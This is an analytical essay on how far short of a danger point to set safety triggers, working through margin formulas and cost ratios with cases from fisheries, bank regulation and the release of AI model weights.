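# Safety triggers for irreversible and recoverable harms: setting the margin, from fisheries and ozone to AI model weights

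## Triggers, safety margins and degrees of irreversibility

Fisheries managers, bank supervisors, nuclear engineers and AI developers all use safety rules that require a protective action to begin when something they measure reaches a value agreed in advance, called the trigger. The main difficulty is deciding how far short of the danger point to set it. A trigger set too close leads to action that comes too late, while one set too far away makes people forgo fish, credit or useful technology unnecessarily. The right distance depends heavily on whether anyone can repair the damage after a mistake.

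Overfishing cut the breeding stock of Pacific bluefin tuna to about 2 percent of its unfished level in 2009–2012, according to *From Overfished to Sustainable Harvests* (2024), by the US agency NOAA Fisheries. The fishing nations began to reduce their catches in 2011. By 2022 the stock had climbed to 23.2 percent, passing the 20 percent target they had hoped to reach by 2034.

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required toxicity test. By then several people had downloaded it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft could not get the model back despite acting so quickly, whereas the tuna managers recovered the fish even though they acted very late.

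### The five parts of a trigger rule

A car's fuel warning light is a familiar trigger rule. The measured quantity is the fuel left in the tank, and the limit, the level at which the harm begins, is an empty tank. The light comes on earlier, at, say, seven litres. Those seven litres are the margin, the distance between the trigger and the limit. The response is to drive to a filling station, and the response time is how long that takes. A driver who runs out still has a fallback, a way to repair or contain the harm once the limit is passed, which in this case is to phone for a can of petrol.

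The margin has to cover the fuel that the car burns during the response, plus any error in the gauge. Seven litres is ample in a city but may be too little in a desert. A sensible pilot of a light aircraft with the same tank and gauge keeps a larger reserve, even if the nearest runway is no further away than the nearest filling station, because nobody can bring a can of petrol to an aircraft that runs out in flight.

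A trigger can produce a miss, which is a failure to act when the limit has been crossed, or a false alarm, which is action when it has not. Setting the trigger earlier reduces misses but increases false alarms. Drivers who refuel at half a tank accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, because each extra stop is only a minor inconvenience. A false alarm is more serious for a fishing fleet, which loses income when it stays in port.

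### If-then commitments and model weights

AI developers write their trigger rules as if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has a stated capability, they will have stated protections in place or stop work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. His main example is a model that could act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment applies if the model could give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably keep determined users from drawing out such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even keep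 the model.

The level of ability in the "if" is the capability threshold. Karnofsky calls it a "tripwire" and recommends a "buffer", or safety margin, in front of it. Developers usually test models on tasks easier than the dangerous one, so that failing the test is good evidence that a model is far from being dangerous. Protections can then start when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. In that scheme the capability threshold works like a limit, but in other work it is closer to a trigger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), for example, defines thresholds as preset values above which developers need extra safety measures. Anyone comparing two companies' policies has to check how each company uses the term, because the same number comes with a margin only when it is a limit.

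Koessler and colleagues also show that a trigger can measure something far removed from the harm itself. The most direct rule would set a tolerable level of risk. US aviation does this for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, allowing no more than one in a billion flight-hours. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide mainly on capabilities, use risk levels to help set the thresholds, and use training compute only as a first filter. The safety margin has to allow for the error added by each step away from the harm.

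The developer guards, or gives away, a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the weights determine the model's behaviour and hold what it has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users only send requests to them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can still do after launch: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to disable two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The reason was a disputed jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals), and Anthropic called the order disproportionate.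 If the order was a false alarm, the company could still undo the shutdown by switching the models back on.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. It says developers should therefore place triggers more conservatively before an open release. It also recommends judging the model by what a well-resourced outsider could make it do with further training, which may undo its safety training. A capability can thus be acceptable in a model behind a provider's controls but too risky in an open-weight one.

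This is a reason for caution, but withholding weights would lose some of the benefits of openness, which Tse and colleagues say include independent scrutiny, safety research and private local use. Karnofsky likewise allows that some risks might be large enough to justify tighter control of hosted models but not large enough to justify giving up open ones.

### Four ways in which a harm can be hard to undo

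For the purpose of setting triggers, harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost within the time that matters. Looser definitions include almost everything or almost nothing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs in one direction, so even an afternoon spent playing tennis is gone for good. With unlimited time and money, on the other hand, hardly anything would be irreversible. Between these extremes, irreversibility is a matter of degree and varies in at least four ways.

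Recovery time is the most familiar measure of irreversibility, but whether a change counts as irreversible depends on what that time is compared with. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) compare two definitions by the UN's climate panel in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*. The panel's fifth assessment compared recovery time with the time the change had taken, while its sixth compared it with whatever time scale is of interest. If a forest burns in a day and regrows in eighty years, the loss is irreversible by the earlier definition. By the later one, it is irreversible over a decade but reversible over a millennium. Buhr and colleagues found 91 environmental papers that made substantive use of these concepts, and about three quarters of them contained no definition.

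Harms also differ in how much they cost to reverse. Sunstein describes irreversibility as a continuum. People can often restore developed land or a lost forest, and the useful question is how much that costs. For the tuna, recovery took years of smaller catches. WCPFC's *Pacific bluefin tuna (extended summary)*, from one of the two commissions that manage the stock, attributes much of the recovery to sustained cuts in the catch of fish up to three years old.

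Recovery can also be incomplete. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore it, or if what can be done is not enough. Pacific bluefin tuna are a mild example. In *ISC 2024 Pacific Bluefin Tuna Stock Assessment Peer Review Summary* (Hicks, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an external review panel called the finding that the stock has passed its target "highly defensible". But the stock is at 23.2 percent of its unfished level, which is a full recovery only if the goal is to keep fishing.

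The last distinction is whether what is lost has a substitute. Pols and Romijn argue in *Irreversible Social Change* that this depends on why people value it. If they value it as a means, another means can replace it, but if they value it for itself, as many value the Javan rhinoceros, another large herbivore in the same forest is not a substitute. Sunstein treats such losses as irreversible in a distinct sense, because the lost thing differs in kind from money, though he adds that this does not make it infinitely valuable.

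Pols and Romijn make two further points that matter for model weights. First, irreversibility is always relative to somebody. A 99-year land lease in Tanzania may be reversible for the country but permanent for the farmers who lose the land. Second, a change can be irreversible because of what it creates, as with nuclear waste. Releasing weights is this kind of change. But under their definition, the new thing must have no functional equivalent, so releasing a model that only duplicates what anyone can already download would not count as irreversible, however many copies circulate. The permanence of a release therefore matters most when the model can do things that available models cannot.

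### Lasting harm and lost options

A harm can be permanent without limiting what decision-makers can do later. If air pollution kills 200 people, to use Sunstein's figure, nobody can reverse the deaths, but the regulator can still tighten the standard next year. Irreversibility here makes the harm more serious. Other irreversible harms also remove a choice. Sunstein takes his example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined authorities unsure whether a redwood forest is worth more as wilderness or as timber. The authorities can wait and still log the forest later, but once they log it, they can't act on anything new they learn about its value as wilderness. Option value is the extra worth a choice has because it keeps later choices open.

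A developer with an untested model is in much the same position as the owners of the forest. Holding the weights back for six months means permanently losing six months of benefits, but the developer can still decide whether to release them. Sunstein warns that the argument does not always favour precaution, because money spent on pollution controls is unrecoverable too. When there may be irreversible losses on both sides, the decision has to depend on their size and likelihood.

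Irreversibility and severity are separate properties of a harm. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) accordingly contains two principles, one for keeping options open and one for guarding against the worst case. Losing a wisdom tooth, in Sunstein's example, is irreversible but doesn't justify special precautions. The bluefin's fall to 2 percent was severe but turned out to be reversible, though only because it stopped where it did. After a 2016 petition to list the species as threatened or endangered, US reviewers concluded that the remaining fish, roughly 1.6 million, were enough to avoid the risk of extinction. The number of fish thus had two limits, and recovery was possible after crossing the upper one but not the lower one.

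Whether a harm is irreversible is separate from how suddenly it happens. The Greenland ice sheet would melt slowly, but its loss would be irreversible for humanity. A power cut is instantaneous but may be over by evening. The distinction matters when designing a trigger because suddenness reduces the time to respond, while irreversibility removes the chance to recover if the response fails or comes too late.

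### Acting on less proof

Law already treats irreversibility as a reason to act before the evidence is complete. The best-known statement of this is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Read literally, the "or" means the principle covers permanent damage of any size, whereas Sunstein would also require the damage to be substantial.

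US federal agencies must disclose any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a proposed project, and courts have insisted that this review come before the commitment, while it can still change the outcome. Some appeals courts went further and presumed that environmental harm was irreparable when deciding whether to halt a project. They made an exception where a halt would itself do lasting damage, for example by blocking a logging road needed to remove diseased trees before the infection spread. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987, though it accepted that environmental harm is often permanent.

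Principle 15 lowers the standard of proof, which means more false alarms but fewer misses. It does not specify the value at which action should start. That value depends on what recovery would look like, and the table roughly places six cases on the four lines. A criticality accident, in the fourth row, is an unplanned nuclear chain reaction.

| Case | Time to recover | Cost of repair | Completeness | Substitute |
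|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed bank | Often days for insured deposits; years after a wider crisis | High, but mostly money | Near full for insured depositors; shareholders lose | Other banks |
| Depleted stock (bluefin) | About a decade | Years of smaller catches | To the target, far below the unfished level | Other fish, in part |
| Ozone layer | Decades | Replacement of the damaging chemicals; no quick repair | Near full for the layer; none for illness in the meantime | None |
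| Criticality accident | Seconds to hours for the reaction; never for deaths | Money for the plant; no price restores a life | Often full for the plant; none for the dead | None for a life |
| Extinct species | Never | No known sum is enough | None | Sometimes for its ecological role; none for the species |
| Released weights | No end in sight once copies spread | No known sum recovers every copy | Hosts can delete their copies; private ones remain | Outside defences, in part |

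## Setting margins where recovery is possible: fish stocks and banks

Many depleted fish stocks can grow back, and an insurance fund can repay most of a failed bank's depositors. Margins are easiest to calculate in these cases because managers can at least estimate how much harm a miss would do.

### Calculating the margin

Suppose a fish stock is shrinking by 4,000 tonnes a year. Scientists survey it every two years, and a cut in catches takes a year to agree and enforce. In the worst case, the stock falls below the trigger just after a survey. Nobody notices for two years, and the cut takes effect a year later, after the stock has lost 12,000 tonnes. If the trigger is less than 12,000 tonnes above the limit, the stock could therefore fall below the limit before the cut takes effect, even if the surveys are perfectly accurate.

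Real surveys contain errors, so the margin needs a second part. Statisticians give the typical size of an error as a standard error. If errors follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of estimates lie within one standard error of the truth. Managers multiply the standard error by a number, z, which is larger the surer they want to be. The whole margin is then:

margin = rate of change × (time between measurements + response time) + z × measurement error

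With a standard error of 10,000 tonnes and a z of 1.645, the second part is 16,450 tonnes and the whole margin is 28,450. If the limit is 100,000 tonnes, managers should start cutting catches when a survey estimate falls to 128,450 tonnes. Surveying every year instead of every two years would reduce the margin by 4,000 tonnes, and halving the survey error would reduce it by about 8,200.

The first part of the margin depends on a forecast of how fast the stock will shrink. If the stock shrinks twice as fast as forecast, the 12,000 tonnes will last eighteen months, half the time managers need.

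### Choosing z from the cost of each mistake

How sure managers should want to be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C be the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a miss, meaning the extra loss compared with having acted in time. If p is the chance that the stock is past the limit, waiting has an expected cost of p × L, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

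p > C / (C + L)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, managers should act once the chance of being past the limit exceeds 5 percent.

Turning that chance into a distance requires two assumptions. The error must be symmetric, so that a survey is as likely to overestimate the stock as to underestimate it, and managers must have had no reason before the survey to expect a larger or smaller stock. The chance that the stock is below the limit then depends only on how many standard errors the estimate lies above it. On a bell curve, that chance is 5 percent at 1.645 standard errors, so a 5 percent threshold gives a z of 1.645. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and z is zero, so managers should wait until the estimate reaches the limit (plus whatever the first part of the formula requires).

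Bank supervisors face the same choice, according to *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A false alarm makes healthy banks spend money on unnecessary precautions, while the insurance fund and the wider economy bear the losses when supervisors miss a troubled bank.

The rule treats each decision as a single bet with a finite loss, so it needs changes when the loss is permanent or the risk recurs.

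### The ICES limit and precautionary biomass

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic, uses a limit and a margin of this kind. The limit, Blim, is the weight of spawning fish below which the stock's reproduction is likely to suffer. The precautionary biomass, Bpa, is higher, and for many stocks it is the level at which ICES starts to advise lighter fishing. ICES's *Technical Guidelines* (2017) describes how scientists calculate these reference points. Arni Magnusson, who wrote software for the purpose, gives the formula as:

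Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the natural logarithm of the spawning stock in the latest year. The logarithm suits errors that grow in proportion to the stock, so a σ of 0.2 means an error of roughly 20 percent. If Blim is 100,000 tonnes and σ is 0.2, Bpa is 100,000 × exp(0.329), or about 139,000 tonnes. When the estimated stock is at least that large, scientists can be 95 percent sure that the actual stock is above Blim.

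ICES presents this as a question of confidence, but anyone who applies the formula is acting as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With other ratios of harm, the trigger for the same stock would change as follows.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Act when the chance of being past the limit exceeds | z | Trigger (limit 100,000 tonnes, σ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 100,000 tonnes |
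| 4 | 20% | 0.84 | 118,000 tonnes |
| 19 | 5% | 1.645 | 139,000 tonnes |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 | 159,000 tonnes |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 186,000 tonnes |

The margin grows much more slowly than the stakes. If a miss goes from 19 to 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the margin a little more than doubles, from 39,000 to 86,000 tonnes. The precision of the measurement can matter more. With a σ of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ordinary 95 percent rule requires a trigger of about 193,000 tonnes, which is a margin of about 93,000.

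The Bpa formula tests only whether the stock is above the limit now. It leaves out the first part of the margin, the allowance for further decline before a cut takes effect, so managers who expect such a decline have to add that allowance separately. If the stock in the example loses 10 percent a year and two years pass before catches fall, the trigger has to rise from 139,000 to about 172,000 tonnes.

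The limit itself is uncertain. An ICES workshop that compared its procedures with those of other countries found that its estimates of Blim were inconsistent, with some below 10 percent of the unfished stock. A later ICES workshop, *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference point*, addressed the danger of setting Blim too low. Some small populations reproduce less well as they shrink, for instance because the fish struggle to find mates. Biologists call this an Allee effect. The workshop recommended always setting Blim above the level at which this effect begins, if scientists can estimate that level. If Blim were lower, a stock that fell below it might be unable to recover even without fishing.

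### How often depleted stocks recover

Whether a ratio of 19 is reasonable for fish depends on what happens after a miss. In *Resilience and Recovery of Overexploited Marine Populations*, Neubauer and colleagues (2013) studied 153 stocks of fish and invertebrates that had become depleted, some more than once. They measured each stock against the size that supports the largest sustainable catch. A stock was depleted below half that size, collapsed below a fifth, and recovered once it returned to the full size.

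A typical stock could recover within ten years if managers quickly reduced fishing below the sustainable rate and the stock had not collapsed. With no fishing, the median predicted recovery time was five years, and the middle half of predictions ran from three to ten years. If managers cut fishing only to the sustainable rate, the median rose to just eight years, but the middle half ran from five to 27.

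Collapsed stocks took longer to recover, and their recovery was harder to predict. Atlantic halibut off New England had been at roughly 1 percent of the target size for about a century before rebuilding began, and its recovery remained slow and uncertain. Species that reproduce slowly also faced long delays. Surprisingly, stocks with a long history of moderate overfishing tended to recover faster than those that had declined quickly. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that fish in the moderately overfished stocks had adapted by maturing earlier.

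Actual recoveries were nevertheless rare. By 2010, only about 1 percent of the stocks worldwide that needed rebuilding had been rebuilt. The main reason seems to be that fishing continued. Of the 62 stocks in the study that were still depleted, only 23 percent were being fished below the sustainable rate, and a third of the 62 had collapsed. Where managers did act, results could be good. Cuts in fishing seemed to have reversed the decline of eastern Atlantic bluefin tuna, for example. In 2009, an international study described in UC Santa Barbara's *Scientists Document Prospects for Recovery of Fisheries, Call for More Global Action* found that curbs on overfishing were starting to work in five of the ten large marine ecosystems it examined.

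These results cover only stocks that scientists assess, and fisheries without assessments may do worse. For assessed stocks, the results support a moderate margin with a fast, deep response. Jeffrey Hutchings, one of Neubauer's co-authors, drew the same lesson in Dalhousie University's *Don't call it a comeback* (2013). He said politicians delay cuts because they fear job losses, but the fishing industry does better in the long run if they act at the first signs of overfishing.

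### Northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador show the harm that delay can do. Catches of northern cod peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). That year's catch weighed more than the entire spawning stock does today.

In the mid-1980s an association of inshore fishers commissioned a report, which suggested that the government's estimates of the cod stock were more than 100 percent too high, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*. The fisheries department's own review confirmed this in 1989, and scientists recommended halving the quotas, but the government ignored their advice. By 1992 the spawning stock had fallen to 1 percent of its estimated peak. The fisheries minister, John Crosbie, then announced a two-year moratorium, which put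 tens of thousands of people out of work.

No ordinary margin would have covered an error of that size. With a σ of 0.2, Bpa protects against an overestimate of up to 39 percent, and an estimate of double the true stock should occur about once in 4,000 assessments. Much more likely, the assumption of symmetric error was wrong and the estimates were too high year after year. A larger z is a poor remedy for biased estimates, because managers who don't know about the bias can't tell how much larger z should be.

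Closing the fishery did not bring the stock back quickly, because cod were also dying from other causes. Those deaths rose sharply in the early 1990s. At their peak, only about 8 percent of cod aged five and over would have survived a year even without fishing, compared with more than two-thirds before. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada links the collapse of the wider ecosystem to extreme cold as well as overfishing. If managers use the formula on the assumption that their action will stop the decline completely, the margin will be too narrow when that action controls only part of the decline.

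The spawning stock reached its lowest point in 1995. It grew mainly between 2010 and 2016, then stayed roughly level until 2024. That year the government lifted the moratorium, which it had announced in 1992 as a two-year measure. ABC News' *Canada ends cod moratorium in Newfoundland after more than 30 years* gives the first season's catch limit as 18,000 tonnes.

The reopening owed much to a change in the limit. Canada sets its limit for northern cod at 40 percent of the stock size that gives the largest sustainable catch, and an upper reference point at 80 percent. Below the limit the stock is in the "Critical Zone", and above the upper point it is in the "Healthy Zone". Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* explains that the 2024 assessment was the first to use a new model and a new limit that scientists had agreed in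 October 2023. These changes moved the cod out of the Critical Zone. The department now acknowledges that repeated downward revisions of the limit have made the stock look better than its growth alone would justify.

On the latest estimates, the stock in 2024 was 1.42 times the limit, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.86 to 2.35. That implies a roughly 9 percent chance that the cod were still below the limit when the fishery reopened, which would fail a 5 percent test. By the cost rule, reopening was justified only if the cost of a miss was less than about ten times that of another year of closure.

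AFP's *Canada's reopened cod fishery on shaky ground* (2025) reported signs that the stock had not fully recovered. The July 2026 assessment is more encouraging, putting the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, up from 338,000 two years earlier. The stock is now estimated at 2.3 times the limit, with a 70 percent chance of being in the Healthy Zone. These figures are still somewhat uncertain because scientists left out recent tagging data that conflicted with the surveys and have not yet found the reason for the conflict.

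The 2026 figures also show the effect of omitting error in the limit, as the Bpa formula does. The published interval for the cod stock alone corresponds to a σ of about 0.13, so a 95 percent rule would need a margin of about 23 percent. The interval for the stock relative to its limit corresponds to a σ of about 0.25, which would need a margin of about 50 percent. Canada's upper reference point is twice the limit, a margin large enough for either case.

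Managers can now use the same assessment to decide how much fishing to allow. Without any fishing, the chance that the stock will be in the Critical Zone at the start of 2029 is 1 percent. It rises to 3 percent with the catch authorised for 2025–26, about 43,000 tonnes, and to 8 percent with twice that amount. A manager who accepted a 5 percent risk could allow about 64,000 tonnes.

Other Canadian cod have fared worse. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) reports that the stock in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence has been in the Critical Zone since 1990 and stood at 30 percent of its limit in 2025. Cod off southern Newfoundland have been in the zone since 2000, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada. *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2026) shows that a third stock, further south, was at 24 percent of its limit in 2025. The possibility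 of recovery justifies a moderate margin, but these stocks have not yet recovered.

### Prompt corrective action for banks

US banking law contains a more explicit trigger rule. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed regulators for acting too slowly against failing banks. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, under which regulators must take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts.

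The table gives two of the ratios that GAO listed in 2011. The risk-based capital ratio compares a bank's capital with its assets, weighting riskier assets more heavily, while the leverage ratio uses unweighted total assets. A bank that fails any of the tests falls into one of the undercapitalized categories.

| Category | Total risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | What regulators can or must do |
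|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | Ordinary supervision |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | May restrict deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must require a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stricter measures, such as dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Separate test: tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Same separate test | Generally must close the bank within 90 days |

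Regulators rewrote the detailed rules in 2013, but the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024) still has the 2 percent test for tangible equity, a strict measure of capital that excludes most intangible assets, such as goodwill. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *12 USC 1831o*, lets regulators set the closure trigger between 2 percent of assets and 65 percent of the minimum leverage ratio. With a minimum ratio of 4 percent, the upper limit is 2.6 percent. Regulators chose 2 percent, the thinnest margin the law permits.

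By the margin formula, 2 percent is a small margin. The limit is zero capital, the point at which a bank can no longer repay everyone. Banks report their finances every quarter and regulators have up to 90 days to close them, so up to six months can pass between crossing the trigger and closure. A 2 percent margin lasts that long only if the bank loses no more than one percentage point of its assets per quarter, and at that rate it leaves no room for errors in valuing the bank's loans.

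Deposit insurance and FDIC takeovers make such a thin margin tolerable. The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000 through a fund that banks pay into. When a bank fails, the FDIC takes over and usually tries to sell the business. Officials told GAO that the 90-day period gives possible buyers time to inspect the bank, which leads to higher bids.

### Late triggers in the 2008 crisis

Prompt corrective action had its first serious test after 2007. GAO followed 569 banks that fell into the undercapitalized categories between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and each failure caused a loss to the insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, far more than a 2 percent margin could absorb. Another 25 banks failed without first falling into those categories.

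The remaining 299 did not fail in that period, but by the end of it 223 were still in trouble, 46 had been dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and healthy. Those 30 may have been false alarms, or they may have recovered because regulators intervened. GAO's figures don't distinguish between the two. Either way, with so few healthy survivors, the trigger was probably coming very late.

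A comparison of failed banks suggests that prompt corrective action did little to reduce losses. Banks that had gone through it lost about the same share of their assets as banks that had not. After adjusting for differences in financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through it, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Fixing prompt corrective action* finds that average loss rates on failed banks were higher after the system was introduced than before. That comparison is hard to interpret because the banks that failed after 2007 did so in an exceptionally severe downturn.

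More than 300 banks had failed by the time GAO reported, costing the fund almost $60 billion. The fund held $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 and was $20.9 billion in deficit by the end of 2009.

GAO's explanation is that banks often record losses on bad loans long after borrowers have stopped paying, so reported capital tends to be too high just when accuracy matters most. Other measures gave earlier warnings. In the third quarter of 2007, troubled loans made up 2.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, compared with 0.8 percent at similar banks that survived. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, more than four in five had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days.

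GAO built a statistical model from several such measures. For early 2008, it estimated that banks that later failed without triggering the capital rule had, on average, about a 20 percent chance of failing over the following year, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks. By the cost rule, intervening at 20 percent makes sense if a miss costs more than four times as much as a false alarm. Intervening at 3 percent would require a ratio of about 32. Across the wide range of plausible ratios between these two, regulators should have acted on the weak banks and left the healthy ones alone.

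### Silicon Valley Bank

Fifteen years later, Silicon Valley Bank failed while reporting plenty of capital. The bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, had grown very quickly and invested much of its new deposits in long-term government-backed bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

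On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities and a plan to raise capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). This was a quarter of all deposits and nearly three times the bank's capital. Hewlett (2023), the head of California's banking regulator, told the Senate that the bank ended 9 March with a negative cash balance of about $958 million. Requests for another $100 billion were waiting on 10 March, when the state closed the bank.

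A bank with $166 billion of deposits that loses $42 billion a day would have none left within four days. If regulators measure capital every quarter and allow 90 days for closure, no value of z gives a useful margin at that speed. At the end of 2022, the parent company's core capital ratio was 12 percent, above the average for banks of similar size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

Supervisors had raised concerns about how the bank managed its cash and other risks since 2018. In July 2022 they began an informal enforcement action, which they had not finished when the bank failed eight months later. The Federal Reserve's written procedures did not specify how many concerns, or which ones, should lead to stronger action, so the early warnings had, in effect, no trigger attached.

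The FDIC first estimated the loss to its fund at about $20 billion, just under a tenth of the bank's assets. The government also chose to protect uninsured depositors, both there and at Signature Bank, which failed two days later. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the cost of that protection for the two banks at $16.7 billion, down from the FDIC's March 2024 estimate of $19.2 billion. The estimates change as the agency sells the failed banks' assets. By law, the FDIC must recover the cost of protecting these depositors through a special charge on the banking industry.

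GAO recommends that Congress add triggers based on other signs of trouble, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated lending or poor management. Federal Reserve officials replied that more specific criteria for action would limit examiners' discretion when new kinds of risk emerge. FDIC officials saw benefits in more triggers but warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one.

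The two crises partly support that warning. *Fixing prompt corrective action* proposes replacing capital ratios with a measure based on bad loans, which would have worked well before the 2008 crisis. It would probably have missed Silicon Valley Bank, whose main losses were on bonds that were still paying in full. But that weakness is a better argument for using several triggers than for relying on capital alone. The past is at least a partial guide, since some of GAO's indicators came from research in the 1990s and still predicted failures in 2008.

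### What the fallback buys

A fallback reduces the harm from a miss, which allows a thinner margin. Suppose a miss would be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm if nobody could repair the damage, but only 19 times as harmful with a working fallback. For the stock with a limit of 100,000 tonnes and a σ of 0.2, the trigger then drops from 159,000 to 139,000 tonnes. The stock can therefore decline by another 20,000 tonnes before the fleet has to cut back.

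The possibility of recovery also makes late action survivable, though other people often bear the consequences. Canada acted three years after its own review had found the error, and northern cod still grew back, but fishing communities lived with the closure for three decades. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank got their money because other banks paid for it.

Even where recovery is possible, a thin margin is safe only if somebody acts soon after a miss. Neubauer and colleagues' results imply that each further drop in a fish stock makes recovery slower and less certain, so a miss does more harm the longer managers wait. The FDIC's insurance fund ran out in 2009 and stayed solvent only in the sense that the FDIC could keep charging banks.

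Regulators can also improve the rule after a recoverable failure. Fisheries scientists plan for such revisions. ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) treats its reference points for sustainable catches as valid for only about five to ten years, because ecosystems change. A revision can also loosen the rule, as it did with the Canadian cod limit, and managers then need to check how much of an apparent recovery comes from the new limit.

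US bank regulators have had several such chances and made limited use of them. In 2011, GAO recommended that they consider triggers beyond capital. The regulators set up a working group, which decided against asking Congress for the change. The Federal Reserve proposed early-intervention standards for large bank holding companies in 2012 but never completed them. After the 2023 failures, the FDIC tightened its own procedures, and Congress has since required a failed bank's regulator to report on how it supervised the bank. But according to GAO, Congress had not acted on the proposal for new triggers by February 2026. In August, the Federal Reserve was still reviewing when its examiners should escalate concerns.

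## How irreversibility changes the best point at which to act

Managers who apply the cost rule to a fish stock or a bank can decide again next year, usually with better information. If this year's choice was wrong but they can undo it, they lose a year. If the choice is permanent, they also lose the later decisions, so the trigger has to allow for that loss.

### The option value argument of 1974

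*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), the source of the redwood forest example, showed how to put a value on keeping a choice open. Claude Henry also did so that year. The argument assumes that one of the choices is permanent, that nobody yet knows what the alternative will be worth, and that some of the missing information will arrive before the next decision. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument in two periods, which the redwood forest can illustrate.

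Suppose that logging the forest now would bring in $10 million in the first period, and that the cleared land would be worth $40 million in the second. If the forest is left standing, it will earn nothing in the first period. In the second, it will be worth $100 million as wilderness if people turn out to value it highly, and nothing if they don't. The authorities estimate a 30 percent chance that people will value it highly, and they will find out whether they do just before the second period begins.

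If they ignore the information to come, they will value the wilderness at its average, $30 million. That is less than $40 million, so they expect to log in the second period anyway. Preserving the forest for now is then worth $40 million and logging at once is worth $50 million, so they log at once.

Authorities who expect to learn can plan to keep the forest if it proves valuable and log it if it doesn't. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40, or $58 million, which beats logging at once by $8 million. The option value is the difference that learning makes to the value of waiting:

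option value = average of the better choice in each case − the better of the two averages = 58 − 40 = 18

This quantity doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, and it can't be negative, because someone who sees the answer before choosing can always do what they would have done without seeing it. In the example, the authorities should give up at most $18 million in the first period to keep the choice open, and waiting costs them only $10 million.

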